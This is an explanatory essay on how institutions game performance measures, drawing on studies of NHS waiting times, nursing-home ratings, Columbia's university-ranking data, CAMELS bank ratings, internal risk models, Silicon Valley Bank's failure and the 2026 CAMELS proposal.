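Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study that estimated how long emergency department patients would have waited without the four-hour limit. The limit shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, but also led doctors to order more intensive treatment and admit more patients. By Bevan and Hood's reasoning, the extra admissions could be a way to end the recorded wait. Yet mortality fell by 14%, which the researchers attribute mainly to the shorter waits. Deaths are hard to misreport, so this result is more persuasive than the official waiting times, although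 it depends on the estimate of what would have happened without the target.

Bevan and Hood's evidence of gaming is compatible with Propper and colleagues' evidence of improvement. The National Audit Office found few falsified records relative to a waiting list of about a million people. Auditors probably missed others, but false records would have had to be far more common to explain the whole improvement.

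### Nursing-home stars

Since 2008 the US government has given each nursing home between one and five stars. Inspectors' findings determine the starting number, and scores for staffing and quality of care can raise or lower it. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found in 2016 that one-star homes typically lost about 8% of their market share after the ratings appeared.

At first, nursing homes reported their own staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. In 2018 the government switched to payroll records covering every day. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the two sources and found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing on the new measure, with an average decrease of 12%.

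Some homes may have reported false numbers, but others may have truthfully reported two unusually well-staffed weeks. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) found in the payroll data that staffing rose around inspections and dropped afterwards. The extra staff presumably helped residents while they were there, but the rating counted them as if they were there all year. Measuring staffing every day removes the incentive to raise it only for the reported weeks, without requiring anyone to prove dishonesty.

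Nursing homes still report many of the quality measures themselves, including the share of long-term residents who have a fall that causes a major injury. Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry (2020) used Medicare hospital claims to identify about 151,000 such falls between 2011 and 2015, and found that homes had reported only 57.5% of them. In 2025 the inspector general of the US health department found that homes were still failing to report 43% of major-injury falls that put Medicare residents in hospital.

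The inspector general found that the nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. Some omissions may be honest mistakes, for instance when staff never learn what the hospital diagnosed, but random mistakes would only add noise to the ratings, not produce this pattern. If two homes each have ten serious falls, and one reports nine while the other reports three, the second appears three times as safe because it left more falls out of its records.

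Nursing homes could also improve their ratings by changing which residents were counted. The government measures how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs, which some homes have used to sedate people with dementia, but it excludes residents diagnosed with schizophrenia. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that one in nine nursing-home residents had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with about one in 150 people overall. Some of this difference is expected, because some people with schizophrenia need nursing care. But the inspector general found in 2022 that the number of residents with a reported diagnosis and no matching Medicare claim had nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019. The government began auditing these diagnoses in 2023 and lowers the ratings of homes that fail.

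The stars still carry useful information. Portia Cornell and colleagues (2019) studied patients who needed short-term nursing care after leaving hospital. Sicker patients may end up in worse homes, so the researchers compared patients who lived at different distances from highly rated homes. They found that going to a higher-rated home led to better outcomes, including lower mortality. Families can therefore use the stars when choosing a home, though with less trust in the parts that homes report themselves.

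### Columbia University and U.S. News

Columbia University rose from 18th place in the *U.S. News* ranking of American universities in 1988 to joint second in the ranking published in 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, thought some of the figures behind this rise were implausible, and in February 2022 he published a comparison of those figures with other records.

Columbia had told *U.S. News* that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted enrolments in the university's online class directory and estimated the true share at 63–67%. Columbia had also reported spending about $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Thaddeus concluded that the figure included a large amount spent on patient care at its medical centre.

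Universities can disagree in good faith about whether a doctor who treats patients alongside students is teaching, so the spending figure isn't necessarily false. Class sizes leave less room for interpretation. In September 2022 Columbia acknowledged that it had used outdated or incorrect methods, and it corrected its share of small classes to about 57%, even lower than Thaddeus's estimate. It also lowered its reported share of full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field from 100% to about 95%.

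*U.S. News* ranked Columbia 18th that month, a drop of 16 places that need not have reflected any change in its teaching. The university stopped taking part in the undergraduate ranking in 2023, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle former students' claims while denying wrongdoing. The false figures inflated Columbia's rank without lowering the quality of its education, though they may have led some applicants to choose it over a university that would have suited them better.

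A university can also make real changes that serve only the ranking. Catherine Watt, a former administrator at Clemson University in South Carolina, said in 2009 that Clemson had tried to reduce classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, while letting a class of 55 grow to 70. Schools respond to a cut-off in the same way when they help only the pupils near a pass mark.

Suppose that a university has two classes of 22 students and one of 55. If it caps the two smaller classes at 19 and moves the other six students into the large one, the share of classes with fewer than 20 students rises from zero to two-thirds. But the average student's class grows from about 40 to 45 people, because more students are now in the large class. Every figure the university reported would still match its class directory.

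The *U.S. News* ranking gave universities credit for spending more per student, whatever they bought, so a university that paid more for the same teaching would have gained points. Such spending is hard to distinguish from useful investment, since higher salaries may attract better teachers. *U.S. News* removed class size from its formula in 2023, which ended the incentive to manipulate class sizes but also the reward for offering small classes.

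Independent records are therefore much better for detecting false figures and patient selection than for measuring net harm. A class directory can show that a reported class size is false, and a Medicare claim can show that a fall went unreported, but neither can show whether students or residents would have been better off without the rating. The heart-surgery and waiting-time studies could address that question because they also covered places without the same system.

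## Bank ratings and risk models: studies of supervisory data

Researchers with access to CAMELS ratings can check them against the public list of failed banks. But the ratings are confidential, so outsiders can't easily repeat the studies of ratings below. Each of those studies has at least one author at the Federal Reserve.

### How well ratings predict failure

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, analysed more than 200,000 examinations conducted between 2000 and 2023 at about 10,000 US commercial banks. About 550 of these banks failed. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within the next three years, while 6% of banks rated 4 and 30% of banks rated 5 did. In the final year before failure, 70% of ratings were 5 and 7% were 1 or 2. But over the final five years, about half of the ratings were 1 or 2.

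They also compared how well the ratings and balance-sheet figures, such as profits, funding and loan growth, predicted failure. The table shows how often a statistical model ranked a bank that went on to fail as riskier than one that didn't. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Each prediction used only earlier data, and every version of the model also included the bank's age.

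| When the bank failed | Ratings | Balance-sheet figures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In 2–3 years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In 4–5 years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Ratings predict slightly better than the accounts for the coming year and clearly worse after that. They still improve predictions at two to three years, where the model does best using both ratings and accounts.

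The main risk that bank ratings miss is rapid lending. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, yet examiners rated them only slightly worse than others. The share of banks rated 3 or worse also stayed unusually low from 2000 to 2007, while credit was growing very quickly. Supervisors, like bank investors, may have underestimated the danger. They may also have been reluctant to restrain banks that still looked healthy, because restraining a sound bank by mistake is costly and unpopular.

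In a discussion of the study, Tomy, an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago, objects that predicting failure a year ahead is too easy a test. Simple accounting ratios have long predicted corporate bankruptcy that far ahead, and an examiner who wants to protect a reputation could wait to give a 5 until the bank is obviously doomed. Supervisors also usually decide when to close a failing bank, so the rating and the failure are not fully independent. The one-year result is therefore good evidence that failures rarely surprise examiners, but weak evidence that examiners notice trouble early.

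The longer-range results may understate the ratings' accuracy, because a bank that fixes its problems after a bad rating and survives counts as a false alarm.

Most of the failed banks were small and failed because borrowers didn't repay, so the study provides little evidence about large banks that fail because of rising interest rates, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023.

### What examiners add to the accounts

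In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what examiners add to the information already in the accounts. If examiners added nothing, a formula could replace them. The study covers 25,245 examinations, from 2005 to 2023, of 2,593 holding companies (parent companies that own banks). The Federal Reserve rated these companies on a separate scale that also runs from 1 to 5.

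The researchers predicted each rating from the company's accounts, its previous rating and, for listed companies, stock-market data. These predictions explain 70–80% of the variation in ratings. An outsider might not have been able to predict as much, because the previous rating is confidential and reflects what earlier examiners discovered.

They then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the actual rating. The average absolute gap was 0.22, or roughly one grade in every five examinations. They interpret these gaps as a mixture of private information and the examiner's own judgement.

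Their main evidence is that gaps were larger where examiners could learn more than the public:

- On-site examinations had gaps about 12% larger than the average gap, compared with examinations done remotely. The difference was concentrated among companies without listed shares.
- Gaps were about 15% smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles away than when it was within 25 miles.
- Gaps were about 20% smaller for listed companies, which investors and analysts already study closely.

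The distance effect persisted when the researchers looked only at occasions when a company changed examiner. The on-site effect was much weaker in that comparison, possibly because few companies switched between the two types of examination.

A rating further from the model's prediction isn't necessarily more accurate, however. An examiner who meets a bank's managers may learn something important or be charmed by them, and either would move the rating away from the prediction. Tomy adds that the gaps also reflect random error and the effect of anything the researchers left out of their model.

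The companies' later results only partly settle whether these gaps reflect useful information or mistakes. After a rating one grade harsher than predicted, assets were 5.9% lower the following year and capital ratios were 0.3–0.4 percentage points higher. After a rating one grade more lenient than predicted, bad loans were higher by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. If lenient examiners had known something good that the accounts didn't show, bad loans should have been lower. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest that leniency lets risk build up. Whether or not they are right, the lenient gaps look more like mistakes than useful information.

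Leniency also varied over time. Ratings were relatively lenient before the 2007–2009 financial crisis and again before the bank failures of 2023. They were harshest in 2014, at 0.08 grades above the prediction, and most lenient during the financial crisis itself, at 0.28 grades below it. Supervisors may have been reluctant to downgrade banks in an emergency. Or accounts may have deteriorated faster than examiners could revisit the banks, leaving the ratings out of date rather than deliberately generous.

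If the leniency was real, the rater rather than the banks inflated the scores, as Goodhart thought could happen.

### Different examiners, different ratings

A bank's rating can depend on who examines it. Under a 1994 law, many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two. Because the rotation follows a calendar, federal examiners don't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse condition. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with assets below $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better.

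Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The difference was largest for the management component of the rating, which leaves the most room for judgement. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no evidence that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to be hired by them.

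Leniency appears to have done harm. States with a larger gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and a higher proportion of their banks failed to repay government rescue money after the financial crisis. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the evidence from the rotation, because a state in a deep recession could have both lenient examiners and failing banks.

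Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study strictness during the crisis. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Because supervisors then concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, an early federal examination led to stricter treatment for years. The early examination raised a bank's chance of failing by the end of 2013 by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4%.

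More failures don't necessarily mean a worse outcome, because the objective is a sound banking system, not the survival of every bank. The banks that failed under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund about 9 cents less per dollar of assets, compared with an average loss of 23 cents. But strictly supervised banks had also reduced their lending by 5.8% relative to others by the end of 2013, a difference that had disappeared by the end of 2018. Tomy points out that such results can't show how strict supervisors should be.

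Individual examiners differ too, even within the same state. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Noisy Experts?* that a healthy bank that deserves a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of receiving a 3 or worse because of who examines it, and a 5.0% chance of receiving a 1. If results were independent across examinations, about a third of such banks would receive at least one undeserved 3 or worse over ten examinations.

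These errors don't cancel out, because they restrict some banks needlessly and leave others with too little supervision. When an examiner's harshness made ratings one point worse, banks raised their capital within a year by 24% of the typical level and sharply cut loan growth. Both effects lasted for up to three years. Banks in states with unpredictable examiners held more capital and expanded their lending more slowly than similar banks elsewhere, apparently as insurance against a harsh examiner. A supervisor might welcome the extra capital, but slower lending leaves borrowers with less credit.

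Some of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the six components. On average, they give management about half the weight, and they weight even fairly objective components, such as capital, differently. Two examiners can therefore agree on every component and still disagree on the composite.

Even so, replacing examiners with a simple formula would make the ratings worse. The part of a rating that the accounts don't explain helped predict which banks would deteriorate, and the ratings did better than a basic model that used only hard data. A later version of the study, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), found that machine-learning models could beat examiners at narrow forecasting tasks but couldn't reproduce the overall assessment. It also found that moderate limits on the weight examiners give to subjective components would make ratings more accurate and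 more consistent.

Beyhaghi and colleagues emphasise the information in the unexplained part of a rating, and Agarwal, Morais and colleagues emphasise the noise, but both groups find some of each. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' data, an examiner who rated other companies one grade more harshly than predicted rated the next one about a quarter of a grade more harshly than predicted.

### Risk weights

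Examiners assign CAMELS ratings, but large banks calculate many of the figures that determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Regulators compare it with the bank's *risk-weighted assets*. To calculate these, a bank multiplies each loan by a *risk weight*, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans.

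The simplest rules prescribe the risk weights. Since the late 2000s, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, has also let banks use internal models if their supervisors approve. A bank using such a model estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a risk weight.

Suppose a bank has $15 million of capital and lends $100 million to each of two companies. Company A has a 0.25% chance of default and Company B has a 2% chance. The table shows what happens if the bank reports 1% for Company B instead, using approximate weights from the Basel formula for an ordinary corporate loan.

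| Reported chance of default for B | Risk weight for A | Risk weight for B | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital (8%) | Bank's capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 115% | $165m | $13.2m | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | $142m | $11.4m | 10.6% |

The capital ratio rises by 1.5 percentage points, although the bank has the same loans and the same capital. The ratio is a proxy for the bank's ability to survive losses, which hasn't changed, so the rise is inflation. If the bank then makes more loans because the higher ratio allows it, the bank becomes less able to survive losses, which is degradation.

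### Evidence that banks lower their own risk estimates

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). The banks moved their loans to internal models one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare these loans with those still under the prescribed risk weights. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under internal models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often.

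The banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under the models, which suggests they knew that these loans were riskier. The models also underestimated defaults by more at banks that stood to gain more from low estimates. An honest forecasting error would not explain either pattern, although it could have led to underestimates, because the banks had built the models from data on better years and a financial crisis followed.

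Interest rates are useful evidence because a bank loses money if it charges too little for risk. It therefore has a reason to give its loan officers accurate risk estimates, although it also has a reason to give its regulator low ones.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks through a single syndicated loan, and each bank makes its own estimate, so any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Good-faith disagreement about a borrower shouldn't depend on which banks are short of capital.

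This comparison doesn't show which estimate is right. If every bank in the group reported a 1% chance of default for a borrower whose true chance was 2%, their estimates would agree. The German study could detect such a shared error because it compared estimates with actual defaults.

Banks' models also affect European stress tests, in which supervisors describe a hypothetical recession and banks estimate what they would lose in it. In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the tests of 2014 and 2016. They estimated what each bank would have lost in the 2016 scenario if it had kept its 2014 model. The banks whose projected losses would have risen the most under their old models also reduced those losses the most by changing their models.

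This pattern is suspicious but harder to interpret than the other two. If a bank's 2014 model happened to exaggerate the effect of a recession, it would predict especially large losses in a harsher scenario, and an honest correction would reduce them. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by using its own models for its stress tests, though this creates a dispute about how much of those models to disclose.

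### Year-end reductions

Banks can also lower a score without changing a model or misreporting anything. The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks on systemic importance, which reflects how much damage their failure could do. The score covers size, links to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business and services that other firms would struggle to replace. The extra capital a bank must hold rises in steps with its score.

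The score has traditionally used figures from the end of the financial year, which gives banks a reason to shrink briefly at that point, a practice supervisors call *window dressing*. Suppose a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets has a score of 335 for most of the year, and a score of 330 or more raises its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 2% of those assets. The higher requirement adds $2.5 billion to the capital it must hold. The bank can avoid this by letting some short-term loans to other financial firms expire in December and renewing them in January, so that it reports a score of 325.

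Research for the Basel Committee found that around the end of the year, banks reduce some of the activities that count towards the score. In March 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year for most of the figures, which is similar to using daily payroll records for nursing homes.

Window dressing leaves the bank as dangerous as before for the rest of the year. It may also harm firms that depend on short-term loans from these banks, because those loans can become scarce or expensive in late December.

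### Who produces the number and who can change it

Self-reporting doesn't seem to fully explain why the two groups of studies differ. Banks produce their own risk estimates, while examiners assign CAMELS ratings, but examiners also use accounts that banks write and have a reason to make look good. If self-reporting were the whole problem, the ratings should be much less informative than they are.

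Examiners can check the accounts and make banks correct them. Correia and colleagues found that banks were much more likely to revise earlier accounts in the month of an examination and just after it. Revisions were more common after federal examinations than after state ones, even though the banks knew the schedule in advance. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of lowering the equity it previously reported and only a 2% chance of raising it. These revisions could explain up to half of the decline in failing banks' capital ratios over their last five years.

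A default estimate is much harder to check than the treatment of one overdue loan, where an examiner can open the file and ask why the bank hasn't recorded a loss. If a bank reports a 1% annual chance of default for each of 100 similar borrowers, and the true figure is 2%, there is still a 40% chance that no more than one of them defaults in a given year, assuming they default independently. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so a model can look accurate for several good years and then fail badly.

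Supervisors can also limit the damage by comparing different banks' estimates for the same syndicated loan, as Plosser and Santos did. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on a floor for risk-weighted assets of 72.5% of what the prescribed weights would give. If the prescribed weight for both loans in the earlier example were 100%, the floor would be $145 million. A bank that reported 2% for Company B would be unaffected, but one that reported 1% would see its risk-weighted assets rise from $142 million to $145 million. That bank would still save most of the capital it saved without the floor, so the floor mainly stops larger understatements.

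To protect against gaming, supervisors also need the authority to adjust a score. They can easily see that a bank shrinks in December and grows again in January, but a formula based on year-end figures still gives the bank the lower score. A CAMELS examiner who noticed the same pattern could take it into account. That authority also allows two examiners to give the same bank different ratings, so protecting against gaming in this way adds some noise.

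Banks can game CAMELS ratings too. Agarwal and colleagues found that some of the changes in banks' accounts associated with federal supervision began before the federal examiners arrived, which they describe as limited window dressing. If banks improved their figures to impress the stricter federal examiners, the true difference between federal and state ratings is larger than the measured one.

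## Silicon Valley Bank and the dispute over rating management

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023. For years, examiners had written to the bank about its weak risk management while rating its management satisfactory. American regulators have since argued over whether examiners pay too much or too little attention to how banks are managed.

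According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. SVB invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds and said it would try to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

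### Satisfactory ratings, critical letters

Examiners explain a bank's CAMELS ratings in a letter to the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, compares SVB's letters with its ratings:

| Date of letter | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk | Weaknesses that examiners had recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Risk management well short of official guidance |
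| April 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Risk managers without enough authority, tools or resources |
| May 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Poor control of credit risk; managers who reacted to problems instead of finding them |
| August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit |

The reviewers concluded that examiners could have justified a Management rating of 3 in May 2021. Examiners kept the rating at 2 because SVB was performing well financially and its weaknesses had not yet led to losses, which the reviewers call "a backward-looking perspective".

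The good ratings also reduced the scrutiny that might have corrected them. At banks of SVB's size, examiners did lighter reviews of areas that seemed low-risk or well run, and SVB had the best possible rating for liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers want it. One examiner typically covered several areas, such as liquidity, interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio. When a larger team that included specialists examined liquidity in late 2021, it found fundamental weaknesses in everything it reviewed. These included failures to follow guidance that applies to banks of every size, so a fuller review could have found some of them earlier.

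That team had taken over in 2021 because SVB had grown so large. By November it was considering a downgrade for poor governance, but the previous examiners had rated Management satisfactory only months before, and the new team wanted more evidence. It got permission to delay the 2021 rating, which it issued in August 2022, lowering both the Management and composite ratings to 3. In November 2022 examiners also decided to lower the rating for sensitivity to market risk to 3, but they had not sent the letter when SVB failed, less than seven months after the August downgrade.

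### Lower measured risk, same bonds

SVB twice changed the assumptions in its own models in ways that made it look safer.

The first change affected the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. Banks estimate how far this value would fall if interest rates rose. Higher rates reduce the value of fixed-rate bonds, but they also make low-interest deposits a more valuable source of funding, which offsets part of the loss. The longer a bank assumes customers will leave their money on deposit, the larger the estimated offset.

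Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of deposits, and interest rates rise by one percentage point. Its assets have a *duration* of 4 years, so they lose about 4% of their value.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in economic value of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.0bn | $1.8bn | $2.2bn (27%) |
| 3 years | $4.0bn | $2.8bn | $1.2bn (15.5%) |

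If the bank's limit is a fall of 20%, it can get back within that limit by assuming that deposits stay longer, without selling any bonds.

SVB exceeded its own limits on this measure for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits after a consultant's study and its own analysis. The reviewers found the change poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. The change lowered measured risk, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". SVB soon exceeded its limits again as rates kept rising.

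The second change affected a stress test of whether SVB could meet withdrawals in a crisis. In August 2022 the test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short after 30 days. In October managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the cash the test required by about $13 billion. Examiners knew about the change but planned to assess it in a review the following year. Their preliminary work in that review suggested that the test already underestimated how quickly customers would withdraw their money. Under the worst assumption they considered, customers would have withdrawn another $27 billion within 30 days.

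The reviewers could not establish why managers made the October change, but both changes made SVB look safer by its own measures. They probably did little to improve its CAMELS ratings. Examiners had already rated its sensitivity to market risk a 2 before April 2022, and they decided to downgrade it after SVB's interest income fell, although its models had predicted a rise.

SVB also made a real, harmful change. The board's formal limit on interest-rate risk covered only the effect of falling rates on income over 12 months. From March 2022, managers removed hedges that protected the bank against rising rates. This helped protect income if rates fell and let them take profits on the hedges, but it left the bank more exposed to rates that were already rising. The change is closer to degradation than inflation, although the desire for profit could have led managers to remove the hedges even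 without the limit.

### Too much attention to process, or too little

People who think examiners pay too much attention to process can point to the events of 2022. Examiners postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 so they could examine governance and liquidity first. In the August 2022 letter downgrading SVB, they cited its board, its risk-management programme and its auditors, but described its liquidity buffer as sufficient. In January and February 2023 they still criticised how SVB managed its liquidity but not how little liquidity it had.

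The earlier years support the opposite view. Examiners recorded that SVB's risk management was weak but left its rating unchanged because profits were strong. If they had cared mainly about process, they would have lowered the rating in 2019, 2020 or 2021.

Each view explains part of the record. Examiners underestimated both the importance of the weaknesses they had found and the financial danger to the bank. The two errors were connected, because SVB's poor modelling made its financial position hard to see. Stress tests are the main evidence of whether a bank has enough cash, so unrealistic assumptions in them are a failure of process that can also hide a shortage.

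The official reviews differ on why supervisors were slow. The 2023 review attributed the delay partly to a change in Federal Reserve policy after a 2018 law loosened the rules for all but the largest banks. Supervisors came under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and needed more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led that review. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had been calling for an independent review since 2023, and in March 2026 she announced that the Federal Reserve had hired an outside firm to conduct one, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

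In *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, Bowman (2026) announced the first results in September. According to The Tribune, the firm, Starling Advisory Group, concluded that staff knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It found that neither the looser rules nor instructions from the previous vice chair had caused the delay, which it blamed on unclear authority and a long-standing culture in which staff were afraid to act unless they were certain they were right.

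Neither review came from a neutral position. Barr had been in charge of supervision for the eight months before the failure, and Bowman was pressing for lighter supervision when she commissioned hers. Both reviews still found that supervisors waited too long for proof, which matters for any reform that changes how much proof a low rating requires.

### The 2026 proposal

On May 19, 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint council of US bank regulators, published a proposal to revise the CAMELS system in the Federal Register. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) puts the number of affected institutions at more than 8,500. The proposal would keep the six components and the scale from 1 to 5, but would make four main changes:

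- Examiners would stop giving Management "special consideration" when choosing the composite rating.
- They would generally rate Management 3 or worse only if weak risk management resulted in "material financial risk". They could also give a 3 for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of the law.
- They would no longer assess three things under Management: the depth of the management team and its plans for succession, its response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, and its willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs.
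- Examiners can currently consider factors outside the official lists. They would be able to do so only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed. The factor would have to be critical to the assessment, and they would have to document their reasons.

The composite rating would change too. Poor risk management could justify a composite of 4 only if the bank's finances had visibly deteriorated or it faced material financial risk.

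Some of these changes might have helped at SVB. Under the proposed text, examiners would consider how changes in interest rates affect a bank's long-term economic value, the measure on which SVB kept exceeding its limits. They would also consider whether the bank has confirmed that it can borrow in an emergency, which SVB was not ready to do. There is also a case for dropping the response to supervisors, because a bank can look responsive by fixing what examiners point out without looking for other problems. In May 2021 examiners credited SVB's managers with being able and willing to address supervisory concerns, but the reviewers later found that the bank's own documents seemed more focused on complying with requirements and answering examiners' findings than on managing its risks.

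The effect of the threshold for Management is harder to judge. When examiners gave SVB a 3 in August 2022, they believed its weaknesses did not threaten its safety. They had not recognised how serious its liquidity and interest-rate risks were, so they would have struggled to show that poor management had resulted in material financial risk. The threshold might therefore have blocked the one downgrade SVB received. It might also have made examiners look harder at the bank's finances, but the record does not show whether they would have found the problem in time.

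The FFIEC also asked whether a low Management rating should be rare and require extra justification when every other component is satisfactory. SVB was close to this situation in August 2022, when its liquidity and sensitivity to market risk were both rated 2 and examiners considered its financial performance satisfactory.

### The case for less weight on management

Bowman, who also chairs the FFIEC, called the revised system "a decisive shift toward transparency, quantitative factors, and predictability", according to Duane Morris. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports that Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wants ratings to depend less on a bank's process for managing risks and more on what materially affects its finances.

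Low ratings for minor faults do real harm. Banks need satisfactory composite and Management ratings to count as "well managed", a status that lets them expand into some activities without asking regulators first. The FFIEC cites research in which downgraded banks increased their lending more slowly. If examiners downgraded some of those banks for poor paperwork when they were otherwise sound, borrowers lost credit for no good reason. Time spent on paperwork could also distract managers and examiners from larger dangers.

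The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that Management had been the most influential component of the composite, particularly in recent years. This agrees with the estimate by Agarwal, Morais and colleagues that examiners give it about half the weight. But it does not show that the weight is too high. Poor management can cause problems in every other component, so an accurate Management rating should move closely with the composite. The agencies would need evidence that composites with less weight on Management predict trouble better. The finding by Agarwal, Morais and colleagues that moderate limits on subjective components would improve accuracy is more relevant, and it supports a modest reduction in Management's weight.

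Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of national banks, supported the direction of the proposal but thought it did too little about "double counting". He said Management ratings have often reflected faults that other components already capture. For example, suppose a bank has a 2 on every component, and an examiner averages them, giving Management half the weight and each of the others a tenth. If bad loans lower the asset quality rating to 4, the average becomes 2.2, which still rounds to 2. If the examiner also lowers Management to 3 because managers approved those loans, the average becomes 2.7, which rounds to 3. Examiners don't actually calculate an average, but a single problem can influence their judgement twice in the same way.

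Double counting is not always a mistake. Two banks can suffer the same losses, one because the largest local employer closed and the other because its managers ignored warnings. A lower Management rating for the second bank adds information about what is likely to happen next. Gould wants each component to add something distinct, but the proposed threshold could work against that. If examiners need evidence of financial risk before they lower the Management rating, it will more often move with the financial components.

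The FFIEC acknowledges that managers may give lower priority to risk-management practices that no longer affect their ratings, and that neglected problems could cost more to correct later. The multitask model predicts this shift in priorities when a rater stops rewarding one kind of work. The FFIEC also concedes that the changes could make ratings less informative, though it thinks this unlikely. It expects these effects to be modest but assesses them only qualitatively.

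### Barr's objection and the large-bank ratings

The Federal Reserve had already reduced the consequences of poor governance for large banks. It rates their holding companies separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under the old rules, a company lost its "well managed" status if it received one Deficient-1, the second-lowest of four ratings. In July 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed letting a company keep the status with a single Deficient-1.

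Barr, still a Federal Reserve governor, dissented, objecting that a company with a serious deficiency in any one of the three areas is not well managed. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve adopted the change in November 2025. It took effect in January 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers* (2025), a company rated Deficient-2, the lowest rating, still faces a presumption of formal enforcement.

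SVB's parent company received a Deficient-1 for governance and controls in August 2022, and its liquidity rating was one step higher. If its capital rating was also above Deficient-1, the parent would have kept its "well managed" status under the new rules. SVB itself would still have lost its "well managed" status because it had a 3 for Management.

Supporters of the change can reply that one weakness should not bring the same penalty as several. A company with plenty of capital and cash may survive poor governance for years. But the three ratings are not independent, because poor governance can lead examiners to overestimate liquidity, as it did at SVB. Satisfactory ratings in the other two areas are therefore less reassuring when governance is deficient.

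Barr has also argued that supervisors need to act on poor management before it damages a bank's finances. By the time a weakness appears in profits or capital, a bank may have few cheap ways to fix it. The same concern applies to the CAMELS proposal. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that reducing scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems.

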